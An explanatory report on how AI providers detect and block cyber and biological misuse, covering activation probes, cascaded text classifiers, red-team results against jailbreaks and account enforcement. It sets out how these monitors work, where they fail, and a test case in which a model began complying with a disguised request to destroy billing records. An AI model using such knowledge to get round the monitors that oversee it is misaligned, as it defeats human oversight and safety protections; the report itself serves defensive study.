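# Activation classifiers and account-level enforcement against cyber and biological misuse of AI models

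## What these safeguards protect against, and the layers they belong to

AI companies use activation classifiers and account-level enforcement to keep customers from using their models for serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. An activation classifier is a small program that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally, and it can trigger a halt before the model finishes an answer. Account-level enforcement involves reviewing what an account or organisation does over time, and can lead to a restriction or a ban. Companies run both alongside other protections, including the refusals they train into a model and identity checks on customers. Much of what outsiders know about these two safeguards comes from the companies' own safety documents.

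### How a provider can observe and interrupt use

Most people use large AI models over a network. A model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on servers controlled by the provider, the company that runs the model. A customer types into an app, or the customer's software sends text through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's servers compute a reply and send it back. The provider can therefore inspect the request, the model's internal computation, the partly written reply and the customer's account. It can also withhold a reply, stop it midway, keep a log or close the account.

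None of this holds for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without them.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer of its network, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, represent the model's internal processing. The model writes its reply one token at a time, so the provider can stop the reply at many points.

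A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually by scoring them, as an email spam filter does. An activation classifier, or probe, scores a model's activations for signs of harm, while a text classifier is a separate language model that reads the text of the conversation. Both need a threshold, the score above which they raise a flag. If the threshold is 0.9, a conversation scoring 0.93 is flagged and one scoring 0.85 is not. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users.

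Two rates describe that trade-off. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, so a detector that flags 80 of 100 harmful conversations has a recall of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so 10 flags in 10,000 harmless conversations is a rate of 0.1%. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a rate this low can put many people wrongly under suspicion. In a million harmless conversations, it produces a thousand false flags.

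### Why cyber and biology, and at what level of capability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists three areas where advanced AI could lead to severe, large-scale harm: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and AI that acts or improves itself autonomously. The first two concern misuse by customers, and both involve a lot of dual-use work, which serves legitimate and harmful ends alike. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Developers therefore cannot simply leave the dangerous material out of a model's training. The Forum warns that removing all dual-use content would severely degrade the model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Much of the knowledge stays in the model, and the safeguards have to govern its use.

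How strong they must be depends on what the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it. (These capability thresholds have nothing to do with a detector's threshold, apart from the word.)

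For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, ties High to meaningful help for a novice in creating a known severe threat. Critical means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

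- It can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws not yet known to the software's makers, at all levels of severity in many hardened (that is, well-defended) critical systems, with no human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. The biology rating is partly a precaution. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory know-how. It scored 56% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, compared with about 31% for a strong human expert. It fell short on a test of common laboratory protocols, even when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are now too easy to show differences between models. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold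 for biology on any of OpenAI's four current tests for that level.

The results behind the cyber rating are more dramatic, but they don't all agree. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, supervising for safety but giving no hints. The model found previously unknown flaws in both. It took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the kernel in less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating therefore relies heavily on OpenAI's own tests and on what counts as hardened. GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the threshold for this rating. OpenAI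 reported that it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out an autonomous attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

Anthropic had drawn a similar line in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyberattacks. The threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic applies the protections, called ASL-3, even when it only cannot rule out that a model has crossed this threshold. It interprets its standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledges that others could interpret it more strictly. It does not promise that the protections will stop all misuse.

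Both companies expect serious misuse to require persistence. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI worries less about a single answer about biology getting past one layer of safeguards, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. For cyber misuse, it assesses risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns, with scenarios such as self-spreading attack code, disruption of industrial control systems or a major intrusion into international finance.

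Reviewing logs and banning accounts depend on this assumption, because they would come too late if one good answer were enough. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might extract a useful plan in a short session and carry it out later without the model. It considers this less likely, left such cases out of its main analysis, and says its protection against them is weaker.

### The layers

In most of these documents, the adversary is a person using a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. The simplest jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request as a harmless one. A universal jailbreak works on many requests without being redesigned for each, so it is far more useful to someone who needs dozens of answers. The companies use several layers of safeguards to defend against jailbreaks.

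| Layer | What it works from | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | The conversation so far | As the model composes its answer |
| Real-time detectors | The request, the growing answer and, in some systems, the activations | Before or during the answer |
| Later review of logs | Stored conversations | After the answer has gone out |
| Action against accounts | A record of behaviour over time | Once a worrying pattern has built up |
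| Trusted access | Verified identity and legitimate purpose | Before the sensitive work begins |

Developers train refusals by showing a model examples of requests to decline and rewarding it for declining them. This training has improved quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying and may find a request that Astra doesn't refuse. Refusal training also changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so further training can undo the change.

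Real-time detectors work independently of the model's own decision to refuse. The detectors in Anthropic's 2025 report are language models that read the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's newer system also uses activations. When the pattern of activations suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. Customers wait while these detectors run, which limits how large and slow a detector can be.

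Log review does not have this constraint, so Anthropic notes that its offline classifiers can outperform the real-time ones. Offline classifiers cannot retract an answer that has already been sent, but they are useful for finding jailbreaks that got through, so that engineers can fix the weakness. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

Account-level enforcement uses what the other layers record. A long run of attempts to chain exploits together is stronger evidence of misuse than a single question about a software flaw. OpenAI may respond with anything from closer monitoring to a ban, an approach it calls "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field. The difficulty extends beyond OpenAI, since the Frontier Model Forum also finds it hard to define abusive patterns without intruding on privacy or flagging ordinary research.

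Unlike the other layers, which restrict help, trusted access gives verified users help that others cannot get. In 2025 Anthropic let some manually vetted customers use models without the real-time classifiers' restrictions, while OpenAI keeps monitoring its trusted users and still refuses them the highest-risk kinds of help.

Stacking imperfect layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose trained refusals and a detector each miss one attack in ten. Only one attack in a hundred gets past both if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten still does if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to keep the two from making the same errors.

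In late 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several versions of a later OpenAI model before its release and found that one layer of safeguards failed while the full system worked. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers. This single benchmark does not show how the same layers would perform against a determined attacker, but it is a fairly clear example of classifiers compensating for a gap in the model's training.

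### Chronology

Text classifiers came first. Anthropic's researchers published theirs, called Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025, and the company made them part of its ASL-3 protections that May. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse and run code, as High in biology and activated the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic and at Google each published systems built on probes. In February OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it later added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling Terra. OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but caused some friction for harmless users. On September 3, 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model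 at the Critical cyber level. The successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on November 17 with the same ratings in both fields, according to system card passages that the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Before release, OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects, and adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests.

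## How a classifier reads a model's activations

The activation classifiers that AI companies have described all take in a model's activations token by token and produce a single harm score. They differ in how they combine evidence from many tokens and in their training examples. These choices matter most to a provider that wants to stop an answer partway, because it needs to know where in a conversation the harm is as well as whether there is any.

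### From activations to a score

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Reflection AI, describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the company's language model Beam. At each layer, Beam represents a token as a list of 5,120 numbers. A person who looks at such a list sees only raw numbers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A probe can work even if nobody knows what each number stands for, because it only computes a weighted sum that tends to be high on harmful text and low on harmless text.

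The simplest version is the linear probe. Write h_t for the activations at token number t. The probe has one weight for every number in that list (together, the weights are w) and one extra number, b, which shifts the result up or down. It computes

s_t = w·h_t + b

The dot means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products". The result, s_t, can be any number, positive or negative, and goes by the name of logit. A second formula, the sigmoid function, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

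p_t = σ(s_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_t))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to 0.5, large positive logits to values close to 1, and large negative logits to values close to 0. Statisticians call this kind of classifier logistic regression, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) treats it as the standard form of probing.

As an invented example, suppose a model has only three activations per token, and a trained probe has the weights (1.2, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −3. Early in a conversation, one token has the activations (0.5, 1.0, 0.2). The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the logit is −2.5 and the score is 0.08. A later token has the activations (2.0, −1.0, 1.0). The sum is now 2.4 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 4.9, so the logit is 1.9 and the score is 0.87. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector raises a flag at the later token. The second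 weight is negative, so a high second activation counts as evidence against harm.

Real probes start from thousands of numbers per token, and their designers have to choose which layers to use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which joins the numbers from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's engineers used a single layer near the middle of their model. Reflection AI tried six probe designs on three layers of Beam. Layer 26 worked best for three of the designs and layer 30 for the other three, so there seems to be no single best layer.

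### Why a probe is cheap, and why it fits only one model

The model has to compute h_t anyway to write its next token, so the probe adds only some multiplications and additions. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate text classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

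In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model, while adding almost no computation. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double a provider's costs. This difference is why a provider can afford to run a probe on every token of every conversation but can rarely afford to do the same with a large text classifier.

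A probe does little arithmetic, but monitoring still slows the servers. They have to pass the activations to the probe, and if the provider wants to stop harmful text before the customer sees it, they must hold back each token until the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect with 64 people using Beam at once. When the probe shared a graphics processor (GPU) with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five GPUs instead of four.

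A classifier that reuses a model's activations is tied to that model, because each weight in w applies to one position in that model's list of activations. The 700th number in Beam's list is unrelated to the 700th number in Claude's, and the lists may differ in length. A new version of the same model can also change what the numbers represent, so Anthropic used Sonnet 4's activations for its probe experiments and Sonnet 4.5's for the probe that guards Sonnet 4.5. Text classifiers are more flexible because words look the same whichever model wrote them. Anthropic built text classifiers from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to guard the larger Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

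The labelled text can be reused from one model to the next. Reflection AI's engineers ran recorded conversations through Beam, including some produced by other models, and collected Beam's activations. Anthropic's engineers also recompute activations each time they train a probe, because the stored lists are so large that fetching them takes longer. They can train several probes at once on the recomputed activations. Retraining for a new model therefore takes some work but isn't hugely expensive. Getting access to the activations is harder. A customer who uses a model through an API sees only text, so normally only the company running the model can add a probe.

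### Combining evidence across tokens

A language model mixes information from earlier text into its activations for each new token. Even so, if a probe scored each token separately, one odd word could produce a very high score in a harmless conversation, and a single flag may be enough to interrupt the customer. All of the companies therefore combine evidence from many tokens, but in different ways.

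Anthropic's method is the simplest. During training, Cunningham and colleagues replace each logit by the average of the last 16:

z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16

The rolling mean favours sustained evidence over isolated spikes. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −1.4, which gives a score of about 0.2 and triggers no action, even though the last token alone would score above 0.999. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of 2 would score 0.88. Accuracy declined with windows much shorter or longer than about 16 tokens.

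In live use, Anthropic substitutes an exponential moving average:

e_t = α × s_t + (1 − α) × e_(t−1)

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the newest token counts for half of the total, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. This has a similar effect to a rolling mean, but the server stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 logits.

Google's engineers wanted to train classifiers on short prompts because training on very long ones cost more than ten times as much for similar results. But customers also send long inputs, sometimes whole documents or collections of code, and a harmful request may occupy only a small part of one. A plain average over the entire input would obscure it.

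Attention pooling partly solves this by allowing some tokens to count for more than others. A small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter list, y_j. The probe then uses two learned sets of weights: v, which measures how strongly the token suggests harm, and q, which determines how much attention the token gets. The combined score is a weighted average over all tokens j:

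score = Σ exp(q·y_j) × (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

The denominator of the weighted average grows with every token, so a revealing token counts for less in a longer input. If it gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, it makes up about half of the average among 99 ordinary tokens but only about 1% among 9,999. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes also raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

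Their remedy was to stop averaging over the whole input. In the version they selected, the probe takes the attention-weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens, and then keeps the highest value that any window reached:

r_t = (weighted average of v·y_j over the ten tokens ending at t)

score = the largest r_t in the input

Harmless text, however long, can no longer dilute a harmful passage, and a single strange token has less influence because its window includes nine others. The actual probe does this with ten separate sets of q and v, known as heads. A simpler variant, MultiMax, drops the windows and takes the highest-scoring token for each head. The engineers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses AI to write and improve programs, to search for new designs, starting from an attention probe. It found one that outperformed their baseline designs.

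Taking the maximum makes an accidental high score more likely on longer inputs, because they contain more windows. Google's study covers only the text that customers send in, while Anthropic's probe also scores the answer as the model writes it.

Reflection AI's design comes closest to giving the probe a memory. Iris first compresses the 5,120 activations from layer 26 to 64 numbers, and then uses these to update a running state of 128 numbers. The update has this form, where m_t is the state after token t:

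m_t = (1 − g_t) × m_(t−1) + g_t × c_t

The probe calculates the new content, c_t, and the gate, g_t, from the current token. A gate near 0 leaves the old state almost unchanged, while a gate near 1 replaces it with the new content. A final linear formula turns the state into a logit, and the sigmoid turns the logit into a score. This kind of network is recurrent because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

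The equation has the same form as Anthropic's moving average, but a gate that depends on the text replaces the fixed α, which discounts all earlier text at the same rate. With this gate, a recurrent probe can learn in training to retain an early sign of what a task is for and ignore a long stretch of routine output. In one simulated test conversation, a user presented the destruction of billing records as ordinary clean-up work. Iris did not flag the user's opening message, but it flagged the later message that asked for the destruction, and then the model's reasoning and actions as it began to comply.

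The probe has 349,697 trainable parameters, about 328,000 of them in the step that compresses 5,120 numbers to 64. The amount of computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets, because the probe's state never grows.

OpenAI published its design in November 2026 in a blog post by Makelov and colleagues, *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. Alfano and colleagues summarise it as a small neural network applied to each token, followed by attention pooling with a decay. In general, a decay makes older tokens count for less, which would be another way to keep a long history from outweighing the latest text. The pooling is the same type as Google's, and a server can update it with little computation by keeping running totals for the top and bottom of the fraction.

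Reflection AI trained several types of probe on the same data to test how much the method of combining tokens matters. Its recurrent probe was better than an attention-pooling probe at locating harm within a conversation, but the two performed similarly at judging whole conversations. The company built its own versions of these designs, so the test does not rank the systems that Google and OpenAI use.

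### Where the training examples come from

A probe's weights come from examples that someone has to label. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to do without labels. They picked individual neurons in open-weight models, based on what made them fire, and used them directly as detectors. These neurons generally beat keyword search at spotting harmful text, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

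Real attempts at building weapons are rare in any company's logs, so much of the training material is synthetic. At Anthropic, language models write exchanges to fit a "constitution", a set of written rules about what a model may and may not provide on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To train the probe, Cunningham and colleagues labelled each exchange with a score from a text classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. A score such as 0.7 indicates uncertainty, but yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They used about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve the probe.

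Google's training set for cyber misuse combined short and multi-turn attacks with harmless material. Some of the harmless material was unrelated to security, such as user traffic with personal details removed. The rest consisted of "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. The engineers left out long inputs because of the cost, and they also left out existing jailbreaks. Both appeared only in the tests. The engineers also trained the same design many times from different random starting values. The results varied a good deal, especially for probes more complex than a linear one, so it was worth training many and keeping the best.

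Reflection AI's dataset focuses on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using software tools. The training portion contains 52,387 conversations totaling 2.1 billion tokens. More than half came from deployment, some came from outside vendors, and an automated red team produced the remaining 17,212. In the red-team conversations, one AI model played the attacker and pursued a given goal against a target model in an isolated or simulated computer environment. The goals covered a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques, and some goals were harmless.

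A conversation with a harmful goal may still be harmless, because the target may refuse, so Reflection AI labelled conversations by what happened in them. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, looking only at the conversation up to that point. When the judge was unsure, it followed both possible answers and assigned a label only if they led to the same verdict. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks for training, of which 234,000 were harmful.

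The judge can call a language model many times for a single chunk, which is far too slow for live traffic. That is largely the reason for training a probe, which learns to approximate the judge's verdicts with a tiny fraction of the compute. Unlike Anthropic's probe, Iris was still improving as the number of labelled chunks reached a million. Differences in design may partly explain this. With 10,000 chunks, Reflection AI's recurrent probe was about as good at locating harm as one that scored each token separately, but it improved more with additional data.

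### How the labels and the loss shape a probe

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy. For a score p, it is −log(p) if the example is labeled "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is labeled "harmless". The score of 0.87 from the earlier example would give a loss of 0.14 if the token's label were "harmful" and 2.04 if it were "harmless".

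Tokens don't usually have their own labels. Anthropic labels exchanges, each consisting of a customer's input and the model's reply. This is a problem for a probe that has to give a score before the exchange is over. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one asks for help with a weapon and the other stays harmless. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the opening paragraph counts as harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The best the probe can do is score this harmless paragraph 0.5.

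Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by letting the tokens with the highest scores dominate the loss. Each token's share is

weight_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ)

where z_t is the smoothed logit and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With a very low τ only the top-scoring token matters, and with a very high one all tokens count equally. Anthropic used τ = 1.

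Suppose an exchange has four tokens, with smoothed logits of −3, −3, −3 and 2. The last token gets 98% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.18, compared with 2.32 if all four tokens counted equally, so training barely penalizes the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.09, compared with 0.57 under equal weighting, so training penalizes the probe much more for the high score at the end. The heavier penalty for false alarms suits a system in which one false flag can cut off an entire answer.

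In Anthropic's tests on recorded jailbreaks, the softmax-weighted loss and the rolling mean each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reflection AI used a variant of the softmax-weighted loss with τ = 0.1, which puts almost all of the weight on the top-scoring tokens. It applied the weighting within each chunk so that every labelled part of a conversation contributes to the loss.

Alfano and colleagues tested how much difference the finer labels make by training pairs of recurrent probes that were identical in design, starting values and training schedule. One probe in each pair learned from a label for every chunk, and the other from a single label for the whole conversation, which was "harmful" if any chunk in it was. The results for the first pair are below, measured only at settings where a probe flags no more than 10% of harmless cases. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance,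 and 1 is perfect.

| Labels in training | Picking out harmful requests | Picking out harmful help from the model | Judging whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Two more pairs, trained at different learning rates (the size of the adjustments to the weights), showed the same pattern. The probe with conversation labels was slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm, by 0.011 to 0.017, but much worse at locating the harm within it. This makes sense because, with one label per conversation, a high score anywhere in a harmful conversation satisfies the loss, even if it falls on a polite greeting or the model's refusal.

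The same judge labeled both the training and test data, so some of the gap may come from the chunk-trained probe reproducing that judge's errors. Still, the gap is large enough to affect how a provider might use a probe. One label per conversation may be good enough for choosing which conversations to review later or counting how often an account causes concern. The provider needs labels for each chunk to interrupt an answer at the right moment and to let the model continue when it has refused.

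### A score is not a reading of intent

A probe's score is high when the activations resemble those that accompanied harmful labels in training. This correlation can be very useful, but it doesn't directly measure what the user wants. If a hospital's security tester and a criminal type exactly the same words in the same setting, the model computes essentially the same activations. The probe then gives both users the same score, and telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation.

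The score lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the user is malicious. Reflection AI, for instance, gave harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight in training, although harmless chunks outnumbered harmful ones by more than three to one in its data and surely do so by far more in ordinary use. Different weights would have produced different scores for the same text. The score becomes meaningful only once engineers have checked it against known cases and chosen a threshold.

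It can also be unclear what a probe is detecting. Examples labeled "harmful" tend to share vocabulary and subject matter, and the probe may rely on these. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its text classifiers did, which is consistent with the probe relying on vocabulary or subject matter but doesn't prove it.

At one setting, Iris flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, but only 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless conversations. When Reflection AI's researchers inspected the flagged chunks by hand, many appeared to contain harmful content that the judge had missed, so spillover from the harmful parts may not explain the whole difference. The probe may sometimes be right where its labels are wrong, but the score alone isn't enough to identify those cases.

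A probe can flag a conversation but can't tell a human reviewer why. As a possible remedy, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are training a pair of models to translate activations into readable text, although their training method does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Anthropic uses a more direct method. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess the conversation after each of its responses. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is at stake, how urgently a person should look at it and whether it refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This gives a reviewer much more information than a probe's numerical score, but only after the response is complete.

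## From a first flag to a blocked answer

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more before the system blocks anything. AI companies seldom let the first kind of detector block answers on its own, because serious misuse is so rare in ordinary traffic that most of the detector's flags would be on innocent customers.

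### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose customers hold 1,000,000 conversations with a model, 10 of which are harmful, and a probe screens them all with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the harmful conversations and about 5,000 of the harmless ones. A provider that blocked every flagged answer would interrupt more than 500 harmless conversations for each harmful one it stopped.

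Now suppose a second check looks only at the flagged conversations and confirms 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Conversations (invented numbers) | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the probe | 9.5 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Confirmed by the second check | about 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The second check misses an average of 0.5 harmful conversations and clears about 4,950 harmless ones. Even so, most of the conversations it flags are harmless.

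If r is the share of all conversations that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = r × R / (r × R + (1 − r) × F)

When r is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator, and better recall hardly helps. Even if a probe caught all 10 harmful conversations, only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double that share.

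Test results can hide this, because test sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic. Reflection AI tested its Iris probe on a set in which 45% of the conversations contain something harmful. On a set with that mix, more than 99% of the invented probe's flags would be correct.

The most demanding assumption in the example is that the second check confirms only 1% of the false flags. The probe has already flagged those 5,000 conversations as harmful, so they are harder to judge than average. Cybersecurity produces many such conversations because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts there closely resemble common defensive requests. If the second check tended to make the same mistakes as the probe and confirmed 20% of the false flags, 1,000 harmless conversations would remain flagged instead of 50. A cascade therefore works best when its two detectors make different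 mistakes.

### Anthropic's cascade

Constitutional Classifiers++, the Anthropic system whose probe averages its logits over neighbouring tokens, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its public tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the customer's request and the model's answer together. The system then combines the two logits:

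z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 2, a score of 0.88. If the text classifier classifies the exchange as harmless and returns −3, the combined logit is −0.25 and the final score is 0.44. If it returns 1, the combined logit is 1.55 and the final score is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5 (also invented), the system would let the answer continue in the first case and block it in the second.

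Anthropic's previous system judged requests and answers separately, which was a weakness because an answer can look innocent until someone reads it beside the request that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research for general readers, a single classifier that reads both sides cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers. It also needed 50% more computation. The engineers turned to cascades to bring that cost down, and Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

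| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier reading both sides of every exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Very small text classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

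The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as running the text classifier on everything, and about one-eighth as much as the cascade that starts with a very small text classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the protected model on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, whereas the first generation of classifiers added 23.7%. The earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues had already found that probes worked well as a first stage.

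The refusal rate of 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025, and January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without its verdicts taking effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. In a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and about 500 would end in a refusal, so the second stage clears roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that reach it. The probe can therefore flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some of the provider's computation but seldom blocks the customer's answer.

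Five hundred refusals per million is still more than eight times the 59 or so that the second check confirms in the invented example. If only 10 exchanges in a million were harmful, at least 490 of those 500 refusals would block harmless ones. The real share of harmful traffic isn't public, so nobody outside the company can accurately calculate how many refusals are mistaken. But a refusal from even a very good cascade is weak evidence that the customer meant harm.

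The size of the drop in the refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% in its 2025 paper on the first generation. The drop is about a third from the 0.073% that the newer paper lists for the previous-generation system. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate designs.

The probe also seems to make different mistakes from a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons-related information. They set each detector, or pair of detectors, to refuse 0.1% of a separate set of ordinary conversations. The probe paired with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers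 did. On these exchanges, a cascade of probe and text classifier did better than the text classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the computation.

The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for testing, which slightly overstates how well the pairs perform. Equal weights did almost as well for the winning pair, though, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on careful tuning.

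### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Anthropic also had red-teamers attack the complete system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all eight test questions that the system should not answer, each at least half as detailed as the answers of a model without safeguards. The red-teamers found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, which was longer than the quickest such discovery took in any of the other systems that the paper compares.

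This is strong evidence that breaking the system takes sustained effort, but the rate in the table, 0.005 per thousand, is based on only one success in 198,000 attempts. If attempts succeed independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three other systems. The table's ordering may well be right, but the attack results alone cannot establish that the final system is more robust than the cheaper of its predecessors. The difference in cost, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

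The number of hours is roughly what one full-time employee works in a year, and a well-funded group or an automated attacker could spend more. The definition of a universal jailbreak is also strict, so an attack that produced useful answers to only three of the eight questions would not meet it.

### OpenAI's pause and its two-tier monitor

OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misuse with two overlapping systems, according to the model's system card. One can pause an answer while the model is generating it, and the other scans all conversations for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

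In the pausing system, a flag from the activation classifiers only stops the text for a moment. The separate check then either blocks the rest of the answer or lets it continue.

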